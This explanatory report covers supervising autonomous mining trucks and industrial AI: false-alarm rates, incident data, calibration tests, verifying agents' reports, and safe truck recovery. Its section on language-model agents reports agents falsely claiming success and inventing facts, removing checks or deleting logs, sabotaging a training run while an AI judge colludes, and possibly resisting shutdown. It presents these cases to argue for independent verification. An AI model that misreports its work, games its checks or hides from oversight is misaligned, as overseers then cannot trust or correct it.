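A good alarm can spare a supervisor from watching every machine, but when faults are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks trucks for a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it detects 95 of the 100 faults and raises 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 per cent, are real.

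Better detection hardly helps, because even if the system caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 4.8 per cent. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

A supervisor who answers every alarm soon learns that about 95 in 100 are false, and each false alarm takes time from another machine. With 25 trucks, each checked once a minute, a twelve-hour shift has 18,000 checks and about 377 alarms. Answering them all, at two minutes each, would take more than twelve and a half hours. The supervisor has to ignore some of them, and can't tell which 17 or so are real without more information.

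In laboratory experiments, people respond less often to alarms that are less likely to be real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real. A supervisor in the example who did this, choosing alarms at random, would answer about one alarm in 22 and so respond to only about 4 per cent of the faults.

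Frequent alarms can also make mine workers less responsive. Northparkes cut the number of fault alarms on its loaders, many of which mattered only to engineers commissioning the system. Staff had to acknowledge every message and had become so used to them that, at least once, somebody failed to react to a critical one. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who describe this case, also report that a regulator suspected earlier network faults had desensitised the workers who boarded two stopped trucks. In *Human systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction*, Burgess-Limerick reports that site visits found frequent nuisance alarms in vehicle cabs, and that the systems did not rank alarms by importance.

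False alarms do not always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings of possible aircraft conflicts at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no sign that this made controllers ignore real ones. The controllers could check the aircraft on radar themselves, and more than half of the warnings were real, which is far better than one in 22. Showing a mine supervisor evidence beside the alarm, such as the truck's last position and a camera view, should help in the same way.

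Requiring a second check before the alarm sounds can help much more. If two checks with the same accuracy were independent, both would detect about 90 per cent of faults, and both would wrongly report a fault in 0.04 per cent of the other cases. About 69 per cent of alarms would then be real, but the system would miss ten faults in 100 instead of five. The second check should use a different kind of evidence, because two readings from one dirty sensor are not independent. Where a missed fault could kill somebody, the machine should stop on the first warning and run the second check before restarting.

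### How much trust 998 incidents can justify

A mine's incident record seems an obvious basis for trust. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), the fullest published comparison, covers 998 haul-truck incidents at one Western Australian mine as it switched from driven to driverless trucks. Trucks with drivers had 968 incidents per million hours, and driverless trucks had 866.

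The driverless rate is about 11 per cent lower, but chance could explain the difference. The comparison is based on 566 incidents with drivers and 432 without. If incidents occurred independently, the driverless rate could plausibly be anything from 21 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. Incidents tend to cluster, for instance on a rainy night, which makes the comparison even less certain.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The full article in the World Safety Journal (2022) lists 136 injuries to drivers and three to technicians working on driverless trucks, or about 233 and 6 per million truck hours, respectively. Most of the reduction comes from having nobody in the cab, where drivers hurt their backs and necks. That is a good reason to remove drivers, but it doesn't show that a truck will stop for a person in front of it.

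The totals also combine very different events. Of the 432 driverless incidents, 190 were trucks leaving their lane and 135 were trucks detecting a possible collision. Many of these detections may show a safeguard working, and without them the driverless rate falls to about 595. Probably no one recorded every occasion when a human driver drifted slightly or braked for another vehicle, so neither total gives a fair comparison.

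Missing incidents could distort the result in the other direction. When the researchers first searched the database for health and safety incidents, they could not find some they already knew about, because staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents as "financial". When a truck slides across a road with nobody in the cab, the incident can seem to involve only a repair expense. The researchers found more incidents after widening their search, but they warn that staff may not have reported every one.

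The article's figures also conflict, without explanation. The overall rate of 921 per million hours fits the totals, but the yearly rates for the site are 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, which cannot average 921 because all of them are lower. The fall of more than 90 per cent reported for BHP's Jimblebar mine comes from these yearly rates, so it needs the same caution.

The types of incident are more useful to a supervisor than the overall rates. The most common hazard for trucks with drivers was a driver's lack of awareness. For driverless trucks it was the state of the road, which featured in 116 incidents. Lost communication featured in another 38. When the network failed, trucks braked at once and often slid out of their lanes. A supervisor should therefore trust the trucks less on a wet road, especially when the network is unreliable. The study doesn't give the number of hours that trucks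 drove on wet roads, so a supervisor can't use it to work out how much less.

The study covers one mine and one make of system up to 2018, and later software may perform better or worse. It did not measure how many trucks a supervisor can watch, so a mine can't use it to justify assigning more trucks to each supervisor. Each mine needs its own incident rates for particular conditions, which requires recording the operating hours in each condition as well as the incidents.

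### Measuring calibration

The operating company can check supervisors' trust in the trucks by asking them to predict a number, such as how many of the next 100 emergency stops on a wet ramp will end inside the lane. This is more useful than asking whether they trust the trucks, because nobody can check that opinion. If supervisors expect 99 and the records show 90, their trust is too high in that situation. They may still act cautiously, so the company must also observe what they do.

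One method is to plant faults, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. In a mine, a simulated truck can appear on the display and stop sending data, leave its lane or show the wrong mode. Supervisors should know that the company plants faults, but not when. The system must remove the simulated truck if a real emergency begins, and should reveal the test as soon as the supervisor responds or the time runs out. Some faults should come without an alarm, to test whether anyone is checking the display, and some while the supervisor is busy.

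If supervisors find 17 of 20 planted faults, the measured rate is 85 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 62 and 97 per cent. Planted faults also make faults more common, so supervisors probably look harder than they otherwise would. This helps safety, but the result is likely to overstate the share of real faults they would find in a mine without the tests.

The company should measure response time from when the evidence first appears on the screen to the first useful action, not counting a click on "acknowledge". It should look at the slowest tenth of responses as well as the average, and compare both with the time available before harm occurs. It should also rehearse a shared failure by simulating ten trucks stopping together, and measure how long the last truck waits for a response.

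Very fast responses can also be a warning, because someone who clears an obstacle in two seconds has probably not looked for it. At the mine in the World Safety Journal study, trucks detected banks of earth that nobody had surveyed and added to the digital map. Staff could not see the banks on their screens, so they overrode the detection, and the trucks reversed over the banks.

The third measure compares the supervisor's overrides with the machine's actual need for help. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that sorts responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 recorded situations without knowing what the supervisor did, and decide in each case whether the machine needed help.

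| | Machine needed help | Machine did not need help |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stepped in | 30 | 60 |
| Supervisor left it alone | 10 | 900 |

The supervisor stepped in 90 times although only 40 cases needed it. A manager who saw only those totals would tell the supervisor to trust the machines more, and the ten misses might then become 15. Sorting the cases by situation leads to better advice. If most unnecessary overrides happened on dry roads and most misses on wet ones, the supervisor trusts the trucks too little when it is dry and too much when it is wet.

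Early overrides are hard to judge because nobody sees what the machine would have done. Researchers have studied this more closely in road vehicles and found both too much trust and too little. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom relied on the car too much, and with 26 safety drivers, who often took over early because they had learned to expect mistakes. The person supervising the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was looking away from the road. A mine can replay an early override in a simulator to estimate whether the truck would have handled the situation safely, but a simulator with the wrong road surface can give the wrong answer.

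If the measurements show frequent misses, the operating company should first reduce the number of machines each supervisor watches or the number of false alarms, then measure again. A supervisor who finds nearly every planted fault with eight trucks but only half of them with 15 has too many trucks at 15, and reminders to pay attention won't fix that. If the misses continue when the supervisor has time to look, the company should next examine the display and the training.

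## Checking what AI agents report about their own work

When a supervisor asks an AI agent to restart a cooling pump, the agent may reply, "Pump 3 is running normally." The agent uses a language model, a program that generates text, to plan the job, operate other software and describe the result. The model generates this reply the same way it generates its other text, so the reply may not be based on a reading from the plant, even though it looks like one. The agent may have sent the start command, received no error message and replied without checking the flow meter.

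An agent's report can be wrong about anything, including which pump it started and whether it did anything at all. Flow meters can be wrong too, but they tend to drift, stick or lose power, and engineers know how to test for these faults.

The value of a success report depends on what the agent reports after a failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95 of 100 restarts and reports success every time. Its reports add no information, because a supervisor who knew its record would already expect 95 successes. If it instead reported success after only one of its five failures, about 99 per cent of its 96 success reports would be true. The operating company therefore needs to measure how often the agent reports its failures correctly, as well as how often it fails.

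### Learned controllers and language-model agents

Some AI systems that run industrial equipment write no reports. One example is a learned controller, which engineers train, often in a simulator, to turn sensor readings into settings for valves and pumps.

An AI controller has run part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. ENEOS Materials uses it on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Staff used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The company and Yokogawa, an automation supplier, trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For six months it only made recommendations, and staff manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller then took over the valves, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns still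 active.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the controller first ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Over the following year, it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after a field test of almost a year, and an ENEOS manager now reports more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model. However, Yokogawa supplied the controller and sponsored the article, and the results come from Yokogawa and ENEOS.

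Yokogawa (2025) also reports that several such controllers run the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Initial results show a 10 to 15 per cent drop in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and a drop of about 5 per cent in power use. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement. Google has used a similar arrangement to cool some of its data centres since 2018. A machine-learning system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses settings, and the local control system checks those settings against safety limits before applying them.

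Level gauges, steam meters and product tests show what a controller did in these plants, so nobody has to rely on what the controller reports. A faulty gauge can still give the controller and the staff the same wrong reading, so the automatic shutdowns need their own sensors.

Robot foundation models are a newer kind of controller, trained on varied data so that one model can perform many tasks, or run different robots, with little extra engineering. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) applied 149 criteria for industrial use to 324 models that can handle objects. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in a few areas and weak elsewhere. The researchers used a language model to help make the 48,276 judgements, so they checked its assessments against those of experts.

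Unlike predictive models, language-model agents do work such as diagnosing faults, scheduling repairs or restarting equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six other countries observe that predictive models are typically used close to the equipment and language models in a company's business systems. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

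That advice is hard to follow because office work can affect safety. An agent that only manages maintenance records can mark a brake repair as complete when nobody has done it, and the truck then goes back to work on a ramp.

### How agents lose track of a long job

An agent is more likely to make an error on a long job. If it has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right and errors are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. An early error can also cause others, because the agent plans its next steps from its own account of what it has already done.

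In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models a simulated vending-machine business with $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agents had to order stock by email, set prices and arrange for someone to fill the machine. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In that run, the agent treated an order as delivered on the expected date and tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived. It later declared the business closed, but the simulation kept charging the daily fee.

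A larger memory would probably not have prevented this. The agents could already save notes outside the model, and the researchers found no clear link between the failures and when the model's working memory filled up. An agent's notes are also its own reports, so if it records a delivery that never came, rereading the note won't correct the mistake.

An agent handling real goods made similar errors. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops Claude, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person.

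These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, and a single shop is too few to calculate a rate. But control room staff would recognize the errors. The agent in the simulation treated an expected event as one that had happened, as a supervisor might assume that a truck has stopped because somebody sent the stop command.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy that describes a job by what should change, what must stay the same, and what the applications show now. The job is complete only if a fresh observation shows that the intended result is present and that everything meant to stay the same has done so. A separate program makes that observation without access to the agent's reasoning. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, since the desired result may have been there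 already.

For a pump restart, the desired result might be a flow above 200 litres per minute, and the settings to preserve might include the vibration limit that shuts the pump down. If another pump was already supplying a shared pipe, flow in that pipe would not prove that the restart had worked, so the check would also need the motor current of the pump that was meant to restart.

The researchers tried the method on 36 tasks in productivity, social and content applications. It met more of the requirements than agents that followed a plan, but used more computing power. They also had 37 people compare it with a chat interface, using replays so that the agent's work was the same in both. People trusted the agent more with the new method and felt more able to recover from errors.

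Trust therefore rose even though the agent had become no more reliable. Some of the increase may be justified, because an error matters less if people can undo it, but the result doesn't show that their trust was calibrated. The checking program also relied on what was on the screen, which would not be enough in a plant. At FirstEnergy in 2003, checking the alarm screen would have wrongly confirmed that all was well, because the alarm system had failed and was no longer showing new alarms.

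### Does it matter that an agent has nothing to lose?

A technician who signs for a repair that never happened knows they could lose their job, but an AI agent that reports the same repair has no job to lose. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that this difference should change how people delegate work.

Institutions trust people partly for their good character and partly because they can investigate misconduct and take away a person's authority. People know this in advance, so it influences what they choose to do. After an AI agent causes harm, engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but the agent had no stake in the outcome when it selected the action. The consequences fall on the staff and the organisation that used it.

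DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that revealed the problem. In a plant, an agent told to keep a pump running could raise the vibration limit at which the pump shuts down. A person could take the same shortcut, but would expect to be held responsible when the pump's bearing failed.

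Training a model to behave well makes such shortcuts less likely, and legal liability gives its owner a reason to be careful. DeBardeleben considers both necessary but holds that neither creates the deterrent that a person feels before acting. Other controls must therefore replace that deterrent before an action goes ahead. In particular, the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

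One objection is that society holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible for what an autopilot does, without expecting the autopilot to fear for its career, and could treat AI agents the same way. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but replies that liability must lead to preventive controls, or it will only settle who pays after an accident.

Future AI systems might also have a lasting interest in their own operation, in which case penalties could influence them. DeBardeleben grants that this is possible but doubts it would make them safer, because a system with something to lose would have a reason to resist shutdown or conceal its defects. People have the same reason to conceal mistakes, which is why some organisations adopt a just culture.

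That reply shows that the original argument overstates what punishment can do. The driver of BHP's runaway train had plenty to lose and still left the air pipe full. Fear of consequences can deter a deliberate shortcut, but it does little to stop people from forgetting a step and may discourage them from reporting it. DeBardeleben acknowledges that people fail constantly, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how much deterrence improves their work or honesty.

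The learned controller at ENEOS also faces no consequences for mistakes, and this has apparently caused no trouble in four years. It can adjust only certain settings within fixed limits, and instruments show the result. Accountability asymmetry matters more when an agent can act in many ways and people rely on its description of what it did. DeBardeleben also concedes that the proposed controls are mostly ordinary safety engineering. The argument is still a good reason not to accept an agent's word the way a mine might accept a qualified technician's signature.

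### Setting up the checks

The procedure below combines CISA's advice with newer guidance on language-model agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA helped write. Both documents are advisory. This report adds the examples from mines and plants.

1. Decide what the agent may do. The newer guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Restarting a haul truck is not low-risk, so an agent could gather the information and draft the request, but a supervisor should give the command.
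2. Put the limits where the agent cannot change them. A separate controller should enforce them, and the agent's account should have no permission to alter alarm settings, shutdown limits or its own access. People also decide in advance which actions need approval.
3. Give each agent its own identity and a responsible person. If an agent logs in as the supervisor, the record will show that the supervisor did its work. The log should name the agent, the task and the person responsible on that shift.
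4. Keep the state of the job outside the agent. A database holds each machine's mode, the open permits and the completed steps. The agent can read it, but only instruments or authorised people can mark a step as done. After an interruption, the agent starts again from the database and not from its own notes.
5. Define success before work begins. The definition includes the result, how long it must last and what must not change.
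6. Confirm success with instruments. As with any other command, the job stays open until a sensor measures the effect. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear for themselves.
7. Store the logs where the agent cannot write to them, and compare its reports with them. The newer guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and also deletes security logs because a user asked it to and its permissions allowed it.
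8. Stop the agent if the evidence conflicts or is missing. The plant then returns to conventional automation or manual control, which works only if staff still practise it.

A mine needs to regularly compare the register of agents from step 3 with the agents that are actually running. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers only on 20 July. The person named in the register as responsible for an agent must also be able to stop it, or naming them serves no purpose. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires government agencies to assign human accountability for agents' decisions, and a mine can adopt the same rule.

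The table shows what the checks might require for some common reports.

| Agent's report | What may have happened | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| "Pump 3 has restarted" | The breaker stayed open, or pump 2 started | Current in pump 3's motor and flow in its own pipe |
| "The brake repair is complete" | The agent closed the job but nobody did the work | The technician's signature and a brake test |
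| "There are no other alarms" | The agent checked one list, or the alarm program had frozen | The full list and a recent test alarm |
| "Truck 14 can restart" | Its position is old, or someone is standing nearby | Confirmation from the field crew |
| "A dirty sensor caused the fault" | The agent produced a plausible guess | Readings before and after cleaning |

An agent's diagnosis of why something went wrong is the hardest kind of report to check. A sensor can show that a pump has stopped, but usually not why. Staff should treat the diagnosis as a suggestion and keep looking for other causes until a test supports it.

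### Who should review the agent?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest that AI agents can check each other's output. This may catch some errors with little effort, but systems with similar training can make the same mistakes.

If two systems each miss 10 per cent of bad actions and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of bad actions. If eight out of ten misses come from a shared weakness, that figure rises to about 8 per cent, so the second system adds very little.

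Reviewers can also share a disposition with the agent they check. DeBardeleben cites simulated tests by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge did not report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection. These case studies don't show how often this would happen in practice, but they are a good reason to give the reviewer different information as well as a different model. For a physical action, a motor-current sensor is better still, because the wording of the agent's report can't affect its reading.

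People can't review everything. If an agent asks for approval 200 times in a twelve-hour shift and each request takes two minutes to check properly, the supervisor spends six hours and 40 minutes on approvals. Most people would start approving requests without checking them. The company should reserve approval for actions that could hurt someone or that nobody can undo, and rely on fixed limits and instruments for the rest. For example, a supervisor should have to approve releasing the contents of a storage tank, but not changing its target temperature by one degree, which is easy to reverse.

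This also helps with CISA's advice to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. A person could add little by approving every small valve movement at ENEOS. Staff there first reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months, and they kept the ability to switch it off.

### Planting false successes

The operating company can test the checks by making some jobs fail on purpose and seeing whether the system accepts them as complete. Engineers might open the breaker on a spare pump and then tell the agent to start the pump. They might also connect a simulated machine that acknowledges every command but does nothing, or let another pump supply the expected flow. They could put a false entry in the agent's notes to see whether the agent goes back to the database. The tests should use isolated equipment, and the people who approve the agent's work should not know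 which jobs will fail.

The company should count separately how often the agent reports success after a failure and how often the checks miss these false reports. If the agent wrongly reports success in 12 of 60 planted failures and the instruments catch all 12, the plant is safer than the agent's record suggests. But 12 catches are weak evidence, because the checks could still plausibly miss about one false report in five. It takes about 60 catches without a miss to be confident that the checks miss fewer than one in 20.

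The engineers can test the checks faster by feeding them false reports directly instead of waiting for the agent to produce some. They should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because an agent that used to report its failures correctly may stop doing so after an update. If the checks accept a false report, the agent loses its permission for that type of job until the engineers find and add the missing measurement.

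## Recovering machines after contact is lost

When a truck loses its link and stops, somebody usually has to go out and get it moving again. Drivers no longer sit in the cab, but the field crew now have to walk up to a machine that may start by itself. The NSW Resources Regulator's guideline for New South Wales mines, *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), tells operating companies to assess the risk of approaching a machine to recover it.

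### The near miss in Western Australia

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state department that then regulated mines, gives the fullest account of how two stopped trucks moved as workers were about to board them. The near miss began when a trailer that provided the trucks' wireless coverage failed. Two trucks stopped, and staff sent two workers to drive them by hand. Staff believed that the vehicles in the area, with and without drivers, had lost contact and that no truck could resume autonomous work.

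The two trucks had not lost contact. Other vehicles nearby had, and the control system was keeping a safety bubble around those vehicles. The two trucks had stopped because of the bubble and were in "exception" mode. In an account of another incident, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes this mode as one in which a truck applies all its brakes. The two trucks would have looked like trucks with a failed radio, but each still had its last command and was stopped until the bubble cleared.

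Somebody then ordered the deactivation of the vehicles in the area, which seemed harmless if no truck could move. As the two workers were about to board, somebody deactivated the last of the silent vehicles, and its bubble disappeared. The trucks returned to autonomous mode, sounded their horns twice and drove forward to carry out their last command. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

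DMIRS lists three direct causes. The workers tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not recognise exception mode, and the deactivation allowed the trucks to resume. The first two concern the workers, who probably could not have known that somebody else was about to deactivate the only thing keeping the trucks stopped.

The contributory causes are more useful for preventing a repeat. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the workers did not look at them. They might not have drawn the right conclusion if they had, because staff did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode. The trucks should have been in suspended mode before anyone went near them. Staff could also override functions the designers had intended as critical safety controls, and the trucks did not detect a person about to board. The network had little backup, so one failed trailer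 started the whole sequence.

DMIRS says that earlier communication faults "may" have made the workers less alert. This is plausible, because each time someone boards a stopped truck without trouble, the next one seems safer, but it would be hard to prove. Fewer network faults would help, and so would a truck that cannot move while someone is boarding, which would protect people even when they aren't alert.

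### The collision at Goonyella

In Queensland, a truck hit an excavator after contact returned. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) briefly describes the collision but does not name the mine. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, published by Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies it as BHP Mitsubishi Alliance's Goonyella open-pit coal mine and dates the collision to "August last year".

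That places the accident in August 2023. The regulator's October 2023 issue gives its incident counts for August, and *autonomous vehicle collision*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reported the accident on 10 November 2023. None of the three sources gives the exact day.

The autonomous trucks on one circuit had lost communication. The excavator's driver lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. A truck was already in position to reverse up for loading. Communication returned while the driver was on the way back to the cab, and the truck began to reverse. The driver could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the arm. Nobody was hurt.

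Jacques le Roux, the state's chief inspector of coal mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. This is plausible but worrying, because it suggests that a truck can work properly and still reverse towards an excavator whose driver is on foot. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the accident a failure of safety systems. Both can be right, because the truck did what its designers intended and the mine had no effective check on whether that was still safe.

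### Why restored contact can be more dangerous

A command that was safe when the control system issued it may no longer be safe when contact returns. At Goonyella, reversing towards the excavator was presumably safe while the driver was in the cab with the bucket raised. By the time the link returned, the bucket was on the ground and the driver was outside, but the truck still had the instruction to reverse.

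A truck stops when it loses contact, as people expect, and they come closer because it has stopped. When contact returns, the truck can start with people beside it, and the horn is their first sign that anything has changed. Contact can return at any moment, for instance when a technician restarts a radio or a vehicle that was blocking the signal drives away.

The same problem can occur without a loss of contact. The trucks in Western Australia stayed in contact throughout, but the obstacle disappeared. In both cases, something temporarily held a truck back, and an old command took effect when the hold ended.

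A collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019 may have had the same cause. According to a press report quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, a reversing truck stopped when it lost communication. When the wi-fi returned, the truck's sensors detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. The researchers thought there had clearly been some kind of communication error. An old command would explain the movement, but nobody has shown publicly that one caused it.

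Three incidents are too few to say how often this happens. Losing contact has its own dangers, such as trucks braking hard and sliding on wet roads. But usually nobody is near those trucks, whereas a recovery brings people close enough to be run over.

### The recovery procedure

The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends that mines have recovery procedures and be able to isolate all or part of the autonomous area, but its code does not set out the steps. The sequence below is one possible procedure.

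1. Declare the loss. Whoever notices it first announces the area and the time by radio, and the supervisor names one person to lead the recovery. If people treat the fault as a routine glitch, they start fixing it separately. The sign of this is a repair that begins before anyone has declared a loss.
2. Freeze the area. The supervisor stops every truck there with a command that only a person can lift, and the system must also apply it to any truck that reconnects later. Drivers stay in their cabs. Nobody may restart a server, repair a radio or deactivate a vehicle without the recovery leader's agreement. A common mistake is to freeze the trucks but not the people at keyboards, and it shows when a vehicle vanishes from the map during the freeze.
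3. List every affected machine, including those with drivers. The list has to cover machines that lost contact and machines that stopped for some other reason. Staff often list only those that raised an alarm. They can catch this by adding the machines on the list to those still working and comparing the total with the gate log.
4. Establish each machine's mode and why it stopped. The most useful question is what would allow it to move again. If nobody knows, the crew should assume that it could move at any moment. The usual error is to blame one fault for every stop. A truck on the "lost contact" list that sent a heartbeat two seconds ago needs another explanation.
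5. Isolate the machine. This starts from a distance, by cancelling its task, suspending it and blocking the road in front of and behind it. A hand-held stop device that reaches the truck directly is valuable here, because the control room cannot suspend a truck whose radio is dead. People may take a stationary truck for an isolated one. If its mode light does not show that it is safe to approach, it is not isolated.
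6. Approach from the side, out of the truck's path. The crew first stop at a set distance, such as 50 metres, and read out the truck's number and mode light. The supervisor must confirm both before they go on. A number that doesn't match means that they are at the wrong machine, as the gang sent to help BHP's runaway train were. At the truck, they switch off its isolator and lock it before anyone boards. If the horn sounds, they get clear. Emergency crews need a briefing from someone who knows the system, and possibly an escort.
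7. Restore the link while the trucks are still stopped, then check that each one's displayed state matches what the crew can see. If somebody has to drive a truck out by hand, the supervisor first checks that it is broadcasting its position, which the truck in the 2018 ramp collision was not. Technicians naturally want to restore service as soon as they can. Fresh data arriving before the recovery leader has agreed to it shows that they have gone ahead too early.
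8. Confirm before release. The supervisor calls everyone in the area by name and waits for each answer. Each worker removes their own lock, and the system deletes the old commands and issues new ones. One truck then moves off slowly before the rest. The typical failure is to take silence for agreement, and the log will show it as a name with no reply beside it.

The order matters most at steps four and five. In Western Australia, staff sent people to the stopped trucks without knowing why they had stopped, then changed the conditions that were keeping the trucks stationary.

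### What would have helped, and what it costs

The table compares four remedies. The losses are illustrative and assume that one shared fault stops ten trucks, each of which normally hauls 300 tonnes every half hour. One person deals with the trucks one at a time, except in the first row, where the system sends new commands to all ten trucks within a minute.

| Remedy | Near miss in Western Australia | Collision at Goonyella | Time per truck | Output lost |
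|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands expire | Would probably not have helped | Would have helped only if no new command followed automatically | 1 minute, all together | 100 tonnes |
| A person must restart each truck | Would have prevented it, if that person knew where the workers were | Would have prevented it, if that person called the excavator first | 2 minutes | 1,100 tonnes |
| A light shows that the truck is safe to approach, and only someone on board can release it | Would have prevented it, if the workers looked | Little help, as the driver was not approaching the truck | 10 minutes | 5,500 tonnes |
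| Staff move the truck remotely | Would have prevented it, as nobody needed to board | No help | 12 minutes | 6,600 tonnes |

The losses grow quickly because the trucks have to wait their turn. If one person takes two minutes to recover each truck, the ten trucks lose 110 minutes in total. A second person would cut the total to 60 minutes. The real loss would also be smaller if the crusher or the excavators, rather than the trucks, limited production.

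Expiring commands are easy to add, but they protect less than they seem to. The trucks in Western Australia still had a working link, so the control system could have renewed their permission as soon as the bubble disappeared. Expiry cancels an old instruction but does not check whether anyone is nearby before the system sends a new one.

A deliberate restart is the most useful of the four. Pressing "reset" should only make the truck ready to accept a start command, which somebody gives separately. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), an international safety standard for these machines, defines a "halted state" as one in which all motion has stopped and a person must act before it resumes. It requires a person to intervene after anyone uses the control room's all-stop command or a separate remote stop device. A truck that pauses by itself for a safety bubble has received neither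 command, so the rule may not cover it. The stop command in step two of the procedure brings the truck under the rule. ISO replaced that edition with *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which it confirmed in 2024, so a mine should work from the newer wording.

Requiring a person to restart every truck after every brief loss of contact would take up supervisors' time and reduce output. If 25 trucks each lost contact four times a day, 100 restarts at two minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes of a supervisor's time and reduce output by about 2,000 tonnes. A mine could instead let trucks resume by themselves after gaps shorter than 15 seconds. If nobody may be on foot within 50 metres of a working truck, walking to one takes about half a minute, so nobody should be able to reach it during such a gap. If nine gaps in ten are that short, the loss falls to about 200 tonnes a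 day.

That exception should not apply where trucks are loading, because the excavator's driver can step out much closer to them. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asks mines whether they have considered having excavators detect when the driver is not seated. The control system could then hold every truck assigned to that excavator. Hill went further, saying that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. This is right for restarts, but applying it generally would stop production for every inspection unless the mine divided its autonomous area into small zones.

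A truck's light should show that the truck is in "approach mode", not just that it has stopped. ISO requires machines to indicate this mode, in which they will not move unless somebody on board intervenes. It is safest for the light to come on only in approach mode, so that a broken bulb keeps people away. The main drawback is that someone has to go back to each truck to release it. A mine can reduce these trips by using approach mode only for the trucks that people need to reach.

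DMIRS also asks mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote driving or a "follow me" function, in which the truck would presumably trail a vehicle with a driver. Both need a communications link, so they may not work during the outage that stranded the trucks unless each truck has a separate short-range radio. Remote driving is slow, and the 12 minutes in the table allow for two kilometres at 10 km/h, but boarding each truck, isolating it and driving it out could easily take 20 minutes, losing 11,000 tonnes of production. A mine that now recovers its trucks by hand might therefore improve both production and safety by switching to remote driving.

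### A recovery drill

The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends desk-top tests and drills that involve everyone on site, followed by a debriefing as soon as possible. A recovery drill needs two separate parts, one to test whether a truck can restart unexpectedly and one to practise approaching it on foot, because doing both at once would endanger the people approaching.

The first part tests the machines, with nobody in the area. The organisers give two trucks real tasks, then cut the link to one of them. They also cut the link to an empty light vehicle, so that the other truck stops for the light vehicle's bubble. They then restore the truck's link, deactivate the light vehicle and restart the traffic server. The organisers should try these three steps in all six possible orders, because the trucks in Western Australia moved only after staff had removed the last silent vehicle.

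The second part tests people, preferably on a night shift. The organisers lock the trucks' isolators beforehand and keep the keys, but the crew must carry out the recovery as if the trucks were live. In the scenario, one vehicle has lost contact without raising an alarm. While the crew are on their way, a technician asks for permission to restore the link. At the final roll call, one person deliberately does not answer.

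The mine passes if it meets all of these criteria:

- No truck moves in any of the six sequences until a person restarts it.
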